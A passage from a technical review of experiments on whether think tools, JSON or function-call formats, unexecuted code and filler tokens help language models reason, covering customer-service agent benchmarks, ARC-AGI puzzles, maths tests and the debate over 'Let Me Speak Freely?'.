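To test this, they assembled 214 pairs of conversations from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1. In each pair, the agent failed a task with forced thinking but succeeded at it without the tool. In the failed conversation, they found the first change to the database, then the last message before it in which the agent asked the customer for a decision. A language model rewrote that message, and the conversation continued from there with the same agent and simulated customer.

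The rewrites added four different things. The first results column gives the share of conversations in which the new first change matched the successful conversation, counting only those where the original first change was wrong. The second gives the share of originally failed tasks that ended in success.

| What the rewrite added | First change corrected | Task recovered |
|---|---|---|
| More words but no new facts | 6.08% | 19.00% |
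| The failed agent's own thoughts | 6.50% | 15.42% |
| Missing facts from the successful conversation | 11.74% | 20.25% |
| Thoughts from a successful attempt with the think tool | 16.35% | 25.55% |

Adding the missing facts corrected almost twice as many first changes as padding did, so what the customer hears can affect what the agent does next. But showing the customer the failed agent's own thoughts worked no better than padding, which is some evidence against the idea that those thoughts contained the solution and the customer only needed to see them. In many failures the agent had probably never written down the important fact. The thoughts in the last row did contain useful material, but the researchers took them from attempts they already knew had succeeded, sometimes after two or three tries.

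The effect on whole tasks is weaker still. Adding the missing facts recovered 20.25% of failed tasks, and adding padding recovered 19.00%. For DeepSeek in retail, padding recovered 25.93% and the missing facts 11.64%. Many of these recoveries may have happened because the agent got another chance. Li and colleagues counted the original failures as zero and did not replay them with the message unchanged, so they did not measure how often a second chance alone is enough.

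The experiment resembles the copied condition from the previous section, except that the rewriting model rephrased the thought and the customer could respond to it. It therefore tests the effect of sharing information with the customer, not the effect of the call format.

A simpler experiment supports the idea that communication was at least part of the problem. Li and colleagues added an instruction to keep the customer as well informed as possible, and tested it both with and without the think tool. These are the combined success rates for retail and airline:

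| Model and prompt | No think tool | Forced think tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, standard prompt | 57.78% | 52.32% |
| GPT-4o, disclosure prompt | 60.61% | 57.58% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, standard prompt | 64.65% | 59.19% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, disclosure prompt | 64.85% | 62.63% |

Forced thinking lowered scores by 5.46 points for both GPT-4o and DeepSeek with the standard prompt. With the disclosure prompt, which gave the agents clearer instructions about talking to the customer, the drop was roughly half as large, at 3.03 points for GPT-4o and 2.22 for DeepSeek.

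The table also includes the condition that Anthropic left out, although with a different prompt and different models. Anthropic's headline airline result compared an agent with neither the tool nor the special prompt to an agent with both. For GPT-4o here, the disclosure prompt helped and the forced tool hurt by nearly equal amounts, so the same comparison would give 57.78% and 57.58%, and a researcher who saw only those two figures might conclude that neither change had an effect.

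### Removing the tool from a puzzle solver

If hidden thoughts cause trouble mainly because a customer needs them, a think tool should do better on tasks with no customer. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (Moghe and Chin, 2026) provides such a test. Each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

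The experiment used DeepSeek V3.2 with its built-in thinking switched off. Five agents studied each puzzle's examples and summarized the patterns they found. Five more read the summaries, and each wrote a program to carry out the puzzle's rule. Software ran the programs on the examples, ranked the programs by how many examples they got right, and submitted up to two different answers. A puzzle counted as solved if either answer was correct.

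All the agents had an optional think tool. When Moghe and Chin removed it from the agents that wrote the programs, the share of puzzles solved fell from 57.50% to 51.75%, a net loss of 23 puzzles out of 400. The 95% confidence interval for the change is −9.00 to −2.50 points. The cost per puzzle fell by 32%, from 25 cents to 17.

Without the think tool, the program writers still had the summaries and could reason in a field of the tool for submitting a program. The think tool therefore added something that this field didn't replace, which may have been the extra tokens or a separate place to work before committing to a program. Moghe and Chin acknowledge that their test can't separate the two. The lower cost without the tool suggests that the agents processed fewer tokens, but it is a poor measure of how much they thought, since every stored thought also makes later prompts longer.

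Other results from the same system make the extra-computation explanation plausible. With the think tool but only two agents studying the examples instead of five, the best score was 52.75%, close to the score without the tool. Reducing exploration therefore had about the same effect as removing the think tool. A useful follow-up would remove the tool and use the freed computation to run more agents.

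The confidence interval covers the choice of puzzles but not the variation between runs, and Moghe and Chin ran each condition only once. They informally estimate that variation at about two points either way, so the loss of 5.75 points is probably real but its size is uncertain. They repeated their main comparisons on a second model, Qwen3-235B, but did not test removing the think tool on it.

The absence of a customer is only one possible reason the think tool helped in the puzzle system. Another is that the system can recover more easily from bad thinking. If a bad thought ruins one program, the examples may reveal the mistake, and four other agents are working on the same puzzle. A customer-service agent has only one conversation, and if it cancels the wrong order, it fails the task.

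Moghe and Chin also got a large gain from written reasoning without a tool call. In their simplest set-up, the model had to answer each puzzle immediately with a grid inside a JSON object, and it solved 15.50% of the puzzles. When they added a "reasoning" field before the grid field and told the model to use it, the score rose to 30.00% and the cost per puzzle rose from 0.2 to 0.4 cents. Qwen3-235B improved in the same way, from 17.17% to 28.28% on a subset of 99 puzzles.

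The model has to write the reasoning field before the grid for the grid to depend on it. The gain did not require a function name, a tool result or a second run of the model. The experiment compared reasoning in a JSON field with no written reasoning, so a paragraph of ordinary text before the grid might have worked just as well.

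## Does reasoning written as functions or JSON beat plain text?

Reasoning written as functions or JSON sometimes beats plain text, but the experiments with the largest gains changed more than the format. Models solved many more maths problems when they could call functions for steps such as checking an answer, but those functions also gave them extra runs and fuller instructions. In other experiments, a required format lowered accuracy, mostly when it left no room to reason before answering or when a weaker model had to fill in a long form.

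### Reasoning steps offered as functions

Ebouky, Bartezzaghi and Rigotti (2025), in *Eliciting Reasoning in Language Models with Cognitive Tools*, gave models four functions that each carry out one kind of reasoning:

- "Understand question" breaks the problem down and names techniques that might help.
- "Recall related" supplies two or three similar problems with worked solutions.
- "Examine answer" checks the reasoning so far for mistakes.
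- "Backtracking" looks for the step that went wrong and suggests other approaches.

All four are self-call tools, so the same model writes the result. In one example problem, Rick is thinking of a factor of 14, Steve is thinking of a factor of 42, and the question is how many numbers they could both be thinking of. The model might start by calling "understand question". The software then pauses the reply and runs the model again with a separate prompt, instructing it to give the relevant concepts and a plan but no answer. The software returns the plan as the tool result, and the original run continues with the plan in its context.

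Ebouky and colleagues compared the tools with "cognitive prompting", an earlier method by Kramer and Baumann. It lists eight steps in the prompt, from restating the problem to verifying the solution, and the model works through them in order in one plain-text reply. On a set of 50 maths problems, the percentages solved were:

| Model | Problem only | Step list in plain text | Cognitive tools |
|---|---|---|---|
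| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.8 | 74.0 | 80.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 79.6 | 82.0 | 88.0 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 48.9 | 47.1 | 60.0 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 52.8 | 66.0 | 80.0 |

The tools beat the step list on every model. They also raised GPT-4.1's score on AIME 2024, a 30-problem school maths competition, from 26.7% to 43.3%, or about five more problems solved. That brought it close to the 44.6% scored by o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model.

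Ebouky and colleagues credit modularity, because each operation runs in its own context, where earlier reasoning can't interfere with it. That may be right, but the benefit would then come from the separate contexts rather than the function calls. A developer could get the same separation by having the model write "I need to check this" in plain text and starting a second run whenever that sentence appears.

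The instructions also differed. The plain-text list includes steps for assigning variables to the unknowns and setting up equations, which suit algebra better than counting or geometry. It has no step for recalling a similar problem or going back to an earlier point. The system prompt for the tools includes instructions not to give up or answer without reasoning, and offers a $1,000,000 reward for a correct solution. The model could also use code as a tool, although the same prompt restricts Python to calling the listed functions. The baseline prompt contained only the problem and the words "Solve the math problem".

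The results for single tools suggest that these shared features produced much of the gain, at least for the largest model. With only one of the four tools, Llama 3.3-70B solved between 74.9% and 79.5% of the problems, almost as many as with all four. Finding similar problems and checking a finished answer are very different tasks, so it would be odd for each tool's specific function to add more than 20 points. A run with the same system prompt and no tools would show how much of the gain came from the prompt. The choice of tool mattered more for Llama 3.1-8B, which scored 50.9% with "examine answer" and 59.4% with "understand question".

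Some of the AIME gain could come from how the answers were marked. A program extracted them, and only the tool prompt and the step list asked for a final line beginning "ANSWER:", so the program may have missed some correct baseline answers. This can't be the whole explanation, because the tools also raised Llama 3.3-70B's score from 57.0% to 74.7% on 500 other maths problems, where GPT-4.1 marked the answers.

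### Code that nothing runs

Code that is never run is more like a no-op call, although the model has to work out the result itself. Reinforcement learning can make a model write more of this code, as a later section describes, but the experiments here kept the weights fixed.

In *Chain of Code* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2023), models write programs that mix ordinary code with calls to functions nobody could define precisely. For instance, to count the fruit in a list that includes a violin and a pepper, the program loops over the objects and calls `is_fruit` on each. Python runs the lines it can. When it reaches `is_fruit`, the language model predicts the return value, and Python continues.

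They also tested versions without Python, in which the model had to simulate the entire program. These are the average scores of text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that is now long out of date, on 23 difficult tasks known as BIG-Bench Hard:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 55% |
| Code, with the model predicting the final answer | 57% |
| Code, with the model also writing out the variables at each step | 63% |
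| Chain of thought in plain text | 72% |
| Code, with Python alone | 48% |
| Code, with Python and the model sharing the work | 84% |

The full method beat plain-text chain of thought by 12 points, but only when Python ran some of the code. When the model had to simulate all the code itself, it scored 9 points lower than with plain text, even though it wrote out the intermediate values. When it didn't write out those values, it did barely better than when it answered directly. Each method had its own worked examples in the prompt, and better examples might have narrowed the gap.

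*Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* (Tong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares reasoning in code with reasoning in ordinary language. Six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, worked on 1,113 problems in areas such as arithmetic, sorting and graph algorithms. In one condition, the prompt forbade code and asked for reasoning in ordinary language. In another, the model wrote a Python program, traced it in words and gave an answer. The researchers then ran the same programs in Python.

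Models solved 17.21% of the problems in ordinary language and 17.37% by simulating their own code. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.30 to +0.61 points, so writing code without running it had at most a tiny average benefit. Running the code in Python raised accuracy to 48.84%. In 33.08% of cases, running the code gave the right answer and simulating it gave a wrong one, while the reverse happened in 1.61%. So for most of the problems solved by running the code, the models had written a correct program but simulated it incorrectly.

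This is good evidence that writing reasoning as code adds little by itself on this type of problem. It is weaker evidence about plain text in general, because Tong and colleagues required JSON output in every condition. Answers can also change while accuracy stays the same, as with the refund decisions in the earlier example.

A second test by Tong and colleagues comes fairly close to moving the same reasoning between formats. They had a model translate its code into prose, then gave it the question with either the translated reasoning or the reasoning it had originally written in prose. Both raised accuracy above that for the question alone, and their scores did not differ significantly. The translation was not word for word, and the model may have added or repaired steps while rewriting its code. Still, if code contained guidance that prose could not carry, the translated reasoning should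 have done worse than the simulation results would predict, and it did not.

### How a required format can change the answer

A developer can ask for JSON in the prompt and hope that the model complies, or enforce it with constrained decoding. Before each token, software checks which tokens the format allows next, sets the probability of all the others to zero and scales up the rest so that they sum to one. If *s* is the text so far and *x* is a possible next token, the new probability is

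P′(*x* | *s*) = P(*x* | *s*) · 1[*x* is allowed after *s*] / Z(*s*),

where 1[…] is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and Z(*s*) is the total probability that the model gave to the allowed tokens.

Suppose the format allows only the words "cancel" and "ask" when the agent has to choose between cancelling an order and asking the customer first. Without this restriction, the model would begin with "cancel" 30% of the time, with "ask" 20% of the time, and with "I" the other 50%, when it would go on to write "I should ask first." Blocking "I" leaves Z = 0.5, so "cancel" rises to 60% and "ask" to 40%. Their ratio stays three to two, but the agent's most likely decision changes from asking to cancelling.

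Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that this kind of masking cannot reduce accuracy under certain conditions. The prompt, the expected format and the reasoning before the answer must stay the same, and the format must allow the correct answer. At each token of the correct answer, masking divides the probability by Z, so the probability of the whole answer becomes

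P(correct answer) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ).

No Z is greater than 1, so the result can't be smaller than the original probability.

The proof is consistent with the cancellation example, even though asking is the right decision there and became less likely, because Nguyen and colleagues count a right answer in the wrong format as wrong. By their measure, the agent improved from 20% to 40%. A person reading the replies would accept "I should ask first" and see a fall from 70% to 40%. The proof is useful to a developer whose software can read only one format, but it does not guarantee that the format preserves the decision the model would have expressed in its own words.

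*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) reports a result that is harder to reconcile with the proof. A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, had to turn 200 requests into calendar entries. When the prompt asked for JSON, 91.5% of the entries were correct, but only 48.0% were correct when constrained decoding enforced the required object. Every entry was valid in both cases. Nearly all the new errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a requested 30-minute meeting.

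If the model was going to write valid JSON anyway, masking should have removed almost nothing. The enforced version may have required different spacing or field order, either of which would change the context in which the model chose the duration. Whatever the cause, an error rate based on invalid JSON would not have shown the problem.

A format can also do damage through the order of its fields. Suppose the model has to produce this object:

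```json
{"answer": "cancel", "reason": "The order is still pending."}
```

A model writes from left to right, so when the decision field comes before the reason field, the reason can justify the decision but can't influence it. Putting the reason first gives the model a chance to reason before it decides. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that on one task, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode put the answer first in every reply, even though the prompt asked it to think step by step.

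Field order matters less for models with extended thinking, which can reason before they open the JSON object. Without extended thinking, a forced function call can have the same effect as putting the answer field before the reasoning. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, tested GPT-4o-mini on hard maths problems. The model solved 60% in free text and 51% in a mode that required valid JSON but no particular fields. When Fan forced it to submit its solution as a function call, it wrote only the arguments, with no reasoning before them, and solved 10%. Length is unlikely to explain most of the drop from 51% to 10%, since the replies in JSON mode were only about 100 tokens longer than the forced calls.

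When GPT-4o-mini could choose whether to call the function, it did so on 8 of 100 problems and solved 57%. GPT-4o often wrote its reasoning as ordinary text before making the call in the same reply, and did about as well as in free text. Forcing a think call should not cause the same collapse, because the argument of a think tool is the reasoning itself.

### The dispute over "Let Me Speak Freely?"

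Much of the belief that JSON harms reasoning goes back to Tam and colleagues. They tested five models of the time on school maths, tracking shuffled objects, and Last Letter, a puzzle that involves joining the last letters of four names. The models generally reasoned worse as the format became stricter. But on classification tasks, JSON mode often did as well as plain text or better, perhaps because it narrowed the choice of answers.

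Some of the losses were very large. On the school maths problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 74.70% when the prompt asked for JSON without specifying the fields, about the same as in plain text. With a specified schema, it scored 49.25%. Almost all of those replies could be parsed, so parsing errors can't explain the drop. Claude 3 Haiku fell further, from 86.99% to 23.44%, but Tam and colleagues report that 60.07% of its JSON replies on this task had parsing errors, so most of its drop may be due to those errors rather than worse reasoning.

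Kurt criticized the comparison in *Say What You Mean*, written for .txt, a company that develops structured generation. He mainly objected that the plain-text and JSON conditions used different prompts. One of the JSON prompts for Last Letter included the instruction "You must use the tool" but did not mention JSON, name a tool or list any fields. The plain-text prompt described the expected answer exactly. Kurt also objected that Tam and colleagues had used a second language model to extract the answers. On one set of recorded replies, the score was 57% with that model's extraction, 35% with a strict search pattern and 61% with a few hand-written patterns.

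Kurt then reran the three tasks with Llama 3 8B and a better prompt, which showed the schema with the reasoning field first. Enforced structure scored slightly higher on all three: 78% against 77% on school maths, 77% against 73% on Last Letter, and 44% against 41% on shuffled objects. He concluded that structured generation improves performance.

Kurt's criticism of the prompts is convincing, but his rerun doesn't quite support the headline. The model that scored 73% on Last Letter was also writing JSON, but without enforcement. With a plain-text prompt, it scored 65% or 66% without enforcement and 68% with it. Enforcement therefore helped a little under each prompt. The JSON prompt did better than the plain-text one, but the two also differed in their instructions and examples. Last Letter has only 150 test questions, so four points amount to six questions. Kurt showed that a sensible JSON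 prompt can avoid the damage, but not that JSON improves reasoning.

Tam and colleagues themselves found smaller effects with a newer model and a newer method of enforcing schemas. GPT-4o-mini scored 91.71% on the maths problems with an enforced schema and 94.57% in plain text, but on Last Letter it scored higher with the schema (86.07%) than in plain text (83.11%).

Experiments by Nguyen and colleagues two years later partly support both sides. They had six Qwen models reason freely about Last Letter, then extracted each answer from the same reasoning with and without constrained decoding. The constraint raised accuracy for all six, by about 3 to 6 points. However, it required exactly four letters, which gave the models information about the answer as well as its format. In further tests, rules about which answers were possible helped more consistently than rules about format alone.

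Even with constraints, reasoning inside a JSON field did worse than free reasoning followed by a constrained answer on four of the six models, about as well on one, and better on one. The results also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. Qwen3.5-9B averaged 77% with the JSON field, but the standard deviation across three wordings of the task was 27 points, so a study that used only one wording could have reached a very different conclusion about that model.

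Nguyen and colleagues also forced replies to begin with "Let's think step by step". This usually raised maths accuracy, but it lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score on AIME 2026 by 6.6 points. Forcing a tool call also fixes the first few tokens of a reply, so it could plausibly help one model and hurt another.

### Choosing tools in plain language

The format could affect which tool a model calls as well as how it solves a problem. *Natural Language Tools* (Johnson, Pain and West, 2025) replaced JSON calls with a plain-language list. The model first writes a line of thinking, then lists every available tool with YES or NO beside each. Software then runs the tools marked YES.

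Johnson and colleagues compared this with ordinary function calling on ten models, in a customer-service role and a mental-health support role. Accuracy rose from 69.1% with function calling to 87.5% without it. Every model improved, but GPT-5 went from 86% to 92%, while Kimi K2 went from 40% to 90%. Open-weight models gained 26.1 points on average and closed ones 10.6. Johnson and colleagues suggest that companies had trained their closed models more thoroughly on structured calls, so those models would have less to gain from avoiding such calls.

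This is a large effect on actual decisions, but the YES/NO procedure differs from function calling in several ways. It includes explicit thinking. It makes the model consider each tool in turn, whereas a model making function calls can overlook one. It also separates choosing tools from the later step of writing a reply to the user. Any of these differences could help in JSON too. A fairer test of the format would use a JSON object with a thinking field followed by a true-or-false field for each tool.

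The scoring probably favoured the list as well. Of the 32 messages, 14 required several tools, and a model passed only if it chose exactly the right set in a single reply. If a customer asked about a past order and also wanted to talk to a person, an agent might sensibly look up the order first and then transfer the customer. With function calling, that would count as a failure because the test ended before the second call. The YES/NO list avoids this problem because the model must decide on every tool at once. Johnson and colleagues did find that function calling failed more often on messages that needed several tools.

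The evidence is also narrower than the 6,400 trials suggest, because they repeat those 32 messages across models, prompts and runs. None of the tools took arguments, either. When another model reworded all the prompts, the advantage shrank from 21.2 to 15.4 points but was still large, so the result doesn't depend on one particular wording.

### Short schemas and long forms

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measures the effect of asking for a format separately from the effect of enforcing it. It tested ten models on maths, science and logic problems in free text and in four formats, including JSON and XML. For the six open-weight models, asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it with constrained decoding lowered accuracy by another 1.6 points.

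Many more individual answers changed than those averages suggest. Of the questions the open-weight models got right in free text, they missed 24.1% when the prompt asked for a format. The net loss was much smaller, so many other answers must have changed from wrong to right. Some of these changes would have happened in a second free-text run anyway.

Three of the four closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, did slightly better with a format than without one, as long as software didn't enforce it. Lee and colleagues can't tell whether training on structured output explains this, because the companies don't publish the details. But when software forced GPT-5.4 nano to write XML, its maths score fell by 59.4 points, and it sometimes wrote a placeholder such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of a solution.

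In a few cases a format seems to have helped by leading the model to reason differently. Nemotron 3 Nano often began its free-text answers to logic puzzles with a table, filled in before it had worked through the clues. A JSON reasoning field made it go through the clues in order, and its score rose. It might also have improved in plain text if it had been told to work through the clues before making a table. OLMo 3.1-32B gave a quick guess with no reasoning in 16% of its free-text replies to the same puzzles, and a required reasoning field largely prevented that.

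Fan found much larger losses with a longer form. The JSON prompt asked for separate fields describing the problem, the known values, the approach, each step with a check, and the final answer. Fan also wrote a plain-text prompt that asked for all the same things without the JSON, which is the control that most earlier comparisons lacked. On difficult maths problems, the scores were:

| Model | Short prompt, plain text | Detailed prompt, plain text | Detailed prompt, JSON |
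|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

The detailed instructions lowered the two weaker models' scores by about 8 points, and writing the answer as JSON lowered them by another 28 and 19 points. Neither change affected Sonnet's score.

Haiku 4.5 lost 36 points in Fan's tests and none in Lee and colleagues', and the schemas explain much of the difference. Lee and colleagues asked for little more than a reasoning field and an answer field, while Fan's schema was so long that many of Haiku's replies reached the token limit before they were complete. Fan attributes most of Haiku's loss to these cut-off replies. GPT-4o-mini's result is better evidence that the format itself lowers scores, because the model still lost 28 points when Fan gave it four times as many tokens and no reply was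 cut off.

Fan proposes that reasoning and formatting compete for a model's limited capacity, so only models with capacity to spare can do both. This explanation fits the pattern, but capacity is hard to measure separately from the losses it is supposed to explain. Sonnet and Haiku had almost identical scores in plain text, so no one could have predicted from those scores that only one of them would struggle with the form. Stronger models may also lose some accuracy. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on competition problems when it had to use JSON, a net loss of 7 problems out of 133.

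Fan recovered most of the lost accuracy by having the model reason in free text and then convert the result, as did Lee and colleagues. In Fan's test, this raised Haiku's accuracy from 54.3% to 82.0%. In *Thinking Before Constraining*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) combine the two steps in a single reply. The model reasons freely until it writes a particular token that switches the constraint on.

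A think tool is similar, since the model writes its thought in a single text field and acts in a later call. If long forms and early answers cause most of the harm, a think call should avoid most of it. But the same comparison gives little reason to expect a think call to beat free text, because reasoning first and formatting later mostly returned the models to about the performance they had without a format.

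## Do the gains come from extra tokens?

Some of the gains may come from the extra tokens. Several recent models do better at arithmetic with meaningless tokens between the question and the answer, so a no-op call could help even if its content were worthless. But many models gain nothing from filler tokens. Small function-calling agents made better calls with a few dozen tokens of reasoning, but worse calls with a few hundred.

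### Why a longer context allows more computation

A language model passes every token through a fixed stack of layers, about 60 in a large model such as DeepSeek V3. At each layer, a token's position gathers information from the positions before it, a step called attention, and then does its own calculation. Attention can use only what the layers below computed at those positions. Later positions therefore can't use a result that first appears in the top layer unless the model outputs it as a token.

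Imagine a model with three layers, in which each position can do one piece of arithmetic per layer. It has to answer this at once:

(3 × 4) + (5 × 6) + (7 × 8) + (2 × 9)

The sum takes seven operations, and the position that gives the answer can do only three. Dots between the question and the answer carry no information, but they give the model more positions to work in parallel. In the first layer, four positions do the multiplications and get 12, 30, 56 and 18. In the second, two positions add these in pairs to get 42 and 74. In the third, the answer position adds those to get 116.

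Dots don't help with this one:

((3 + 4) × 6 − 2) × 5

The calculation takes four operations, each of which needs the previous result. Three layers can compute 7, 42 and then 40, but adding dots doesn't add a fourth layer. If the model writes "40" in its reasoning, that token enters at the bottom layer, and one more operation gives 200.

Real models can do much more per layer, and they can also compute at the question's own tokens, but the same limit applies. *Think before you speak* (Goyal, Ji and colleagues, 2023) estimates that a model with *L* layers can perform roughly *M* × *L* operations in sequence if it writes *M* reasoning tokens, but only *L* if it uses *M* filler tokens. Written reasoning can take a model beyond TC⁰, roughly the class of problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve, but *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) explains that even a very large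 amount of filler cannot.

An agent checking an order against five separate rules faces a decision like the first sum, so filler might help. If each answer determines which rule to check next, the decision is more like the second sum, and the agent may need to write something meaningful.

### Early models had to learn to use filler

Models tested in 2023 gained little from filler tokens. Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic replaced written reasoning with dots and saw no benefit. Goyal and colleagues found the same when they added 10 or 50 dots to prompts for an ordinary one-billion-parameter model.

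Goyal and colleagues then trained a similar model from scratch, inserting a "pause" token at random points in its pre-training text. They also put pauses before the answers when they fine-tuned the model on nine tasks. It beat the ordinary model on eight of them. Exact answers on SQuAD, a reading test, rose by 18 points, but accuracy on school maths rose only from 7.5% to 8.5%. This difference fits the idea that filler helps with parallel work, though the model was too weak at maths to test the idea well. When the pauses appeared only in fine-tuning, the gains were fewer and smaller, and the maths score fell.

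Pfau and colleagues chose a task that suits filler tokens. They trained a tiny four-layer model to decide whether any three entries in a list add up to zero when each digit is summed separately, without carrying. On lists of 12 entries, the model scored 66% when it had to answer immediately, which was close to guessing, and 100% when dots came before the answer.

The model learned this only from training data in which half the examples showed the working, broken into sums of pairs that it could compute independently, and the other half had dots in place of the working. Training on dots alone gave no benefit. Training on working in which later steps depended on earlier ones also gave no benefit in eight runs out of nine. Pfau and colleagues expected ordinary text to contain mostly this dependent kind of working, so they thought the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from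 filler.

### Newer models can gain without special training

Some later models do benefit. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, made models answer maths problems immediately, with no written reasoning. In some runs the prompt counted upwards from 1 after the problem, and in others it repeated the problem. These are the scores on arithmetic problems with five to seven operations:

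| Model | Problem once | With counting to 100 | Problem ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 58.7% | 59.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28.3% | 35.0% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 31.8% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 26.2% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o | 15.0% | 14.2% | 14.3% |

On 907 fairly easy competition problems, counting to 300 raised Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45.2% to 51.0%. Dots and Latin placeholder text worked about as well.

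Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* and got nearly the same result for Opus 4.5 on arithmetic, a rise from 45.8% to 57.0%. GPT-5.2 gained 3.0 points on arithmetic but lost 2.3 on multiplication, and GLM-5 showed no reliable gain on either. The largest improvement, 30 points for Claude Opus 4.6, is doubtful because the model's service doesn't let researchers write the start of a reply. Baherwani and colleagues warn that this may have affected which attempts they could count.

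The choice of filler also matters, which counts against the idea that any extra tokens will do. Qwen3.5-397B solved about 90% of multiplication problems without filler. Lists of animals or colours reduced that to almost zero, because the model wrote long replies instead of following the short answer format. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) found that the best type and amount of filler differed among the smaller open models it tested.

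The best evidence that models do useful computation on filler tokens comes from Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*. They asked DeepSeek V3 for sums such as the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon, then read its activations at each filler dot. The first number tended to appear in the early dots, the second in later ones, and the total in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered incorrectly, both numbers still appeared in the activations but the total did not.

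Brauer and colleagues tested whether the model used this information by copying the stored activations at the dots from one question into another. In a simpler task with one fact to look up, this moved the first question's answer from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible answers to the second question. The model gave that answer 13% of the time.

Their largest gain was on chained equations, where DeepSeek V3 went from 31.1% to 61.0%. This is consistent with the second toy sum, even though each equation depended on an earlier one, because the chains were short enough to fit within the model's layers. The intermediate values appeared in the same order of layers with or without filler, so the dots gave the model more room for the calculation without making the calculation any deeper.

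### Other reasons why extra text can help

Filler sometimes improves accuracy even when the model can't use it to work on the question. In *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025) put rows of slashes before the question, so the computation at those tokens couldn't use it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still improved from 72.3% to 74.6% on a set of maths problems. Shi and colleagues attribute this to a general shift in the model's activations, and they got similar gains by shifting the activations directly. In one case, Baherwani and colleagues also found that Qwen3-235B kept its gain on multiplication when they blocked the filler from attending to anything before it. Brauer and colleagues, by contrast, saw no gain on their tasks from filler placed before the question. Filler may therefore have two effects, only one of which involves extra computation on the problem.

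Repeating the question, by contrast, helps because a model processes each token using only the tokens before it, so it processes the start of a question without knowing the end. With a second copy, it can process every part of the question using the whole. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) tested this in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* on seven models instructed not to reason. Repetition significantly improved results in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test and significantly worsened them in none. Padding the prompt to the same length with dots didn't help, although that prompt also told the model to ignore the dots.

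Restating the customer's request at the start of a think call could help in the same way, but so could restating it at the start of a plain-text reply. When Leviathan and colleagues let the models reason step by step, repetition made no significant difference in 22 of 28 tests. They point out that such reasoning often starts by repeating the question anyway.

### More reasoning can make function calls worse

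If extra tokens were what mattered, longer reasoning should generally beat shorter reasoning. Qi (2026), in *Brief Is Better*, tested this on 200 function-calling tasks. Each gave the model a request and usually two to four functions, and it had to choose the right one and fill in the arguments. The model reasoned in plain text up to a fixed limit, after which the software cut it off and asked for the call. The percentages of correct calls were:

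| Reasoning limit (tokens) | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Phi-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.0 | 40.5 | 29.5 |
| 32 | 64.0 | 82.5 | 86.0 |
| 64 | 58.0 | 78.5 | 83.5 |
| 128 | 51.5 | 36.0 | 74.5 |
| 256 | 25.0 | 18.0 | 66.5 |
| 512 | 22.5 | 14.0 | 57.5 |

All three models did best with 32 tokens, and both Qwen models did worse with 256 than with none. For the smallest model, 32 tokens cut the share of tasks in which it chose the wrong function from 30.5% to 1.5%. At 256 tokens the share was back up to 28.0%, and in another 18.0% of tasks the model called a function that wasn't on the list.

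Qi also tried adapting the limit to each task. The rule measured how unsure the model was about which function to call, then allowed either 32 tokens or none. The best version only tied with always allowing 32. However, 32 isn't necessarily the ideal limit, since 16 tokens raised the smallest model's score to 71.5%. A better rule might also improve results, since choosing the best limit for each task with hindsight would have given 83.5%, but the model's initial uncertainty wasn't enough to identify those limits.

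The sharp drop in accuracy at long token limits may exaggerate the harm of longer reasoning. The Qwen models always wrote until they reached the limit, even if they had already found an answer. In one weather task, the smallest model chose correctly after 32 tokens, but after 256 it called a made-up function named "photosynthesis.process". It seems to have drifted into another exercise rather than overthought the question. Phi-3-mini often stopped by itself and lost much less accuracy. Qi attributes the decline to worse reasoning. Repeating the format instructions didn't prevent the decline, but the models still wrote the surplus text in that test. Models trained to reason at length might also behave differently.

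The content of the first few tokens seems to have mattered more than their number. Qi wrote a template that ended with "Function:", so the model had to name a function immediately and then list the main arguments. This used at most 30 tokens, scored the same 64.0% as free reasoning with a limit of 32, and eliminated wrong choices of function. The model had no more room to reason before naming a function than when it answered directly in JSON. The wording of the template may therefore have changed the choice, unless the model often corrected itself when it wrote the final call.

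### What should a call full of dots do?

On this evidence, a think call containing only dots should help some recent models with arithmetic when they can't reason in any other way. Claude Opus 4.5 might gain around ten points, GPT-4o should gain nothing, and Gemini 3 Pro might get worse. A model with extended thinking switched on should gain little, because it already has plenty of tokens. We have hardly any basis for predicting the effect on customer-service decisions, because the main filler experiments used questions with one short, checkable answer.

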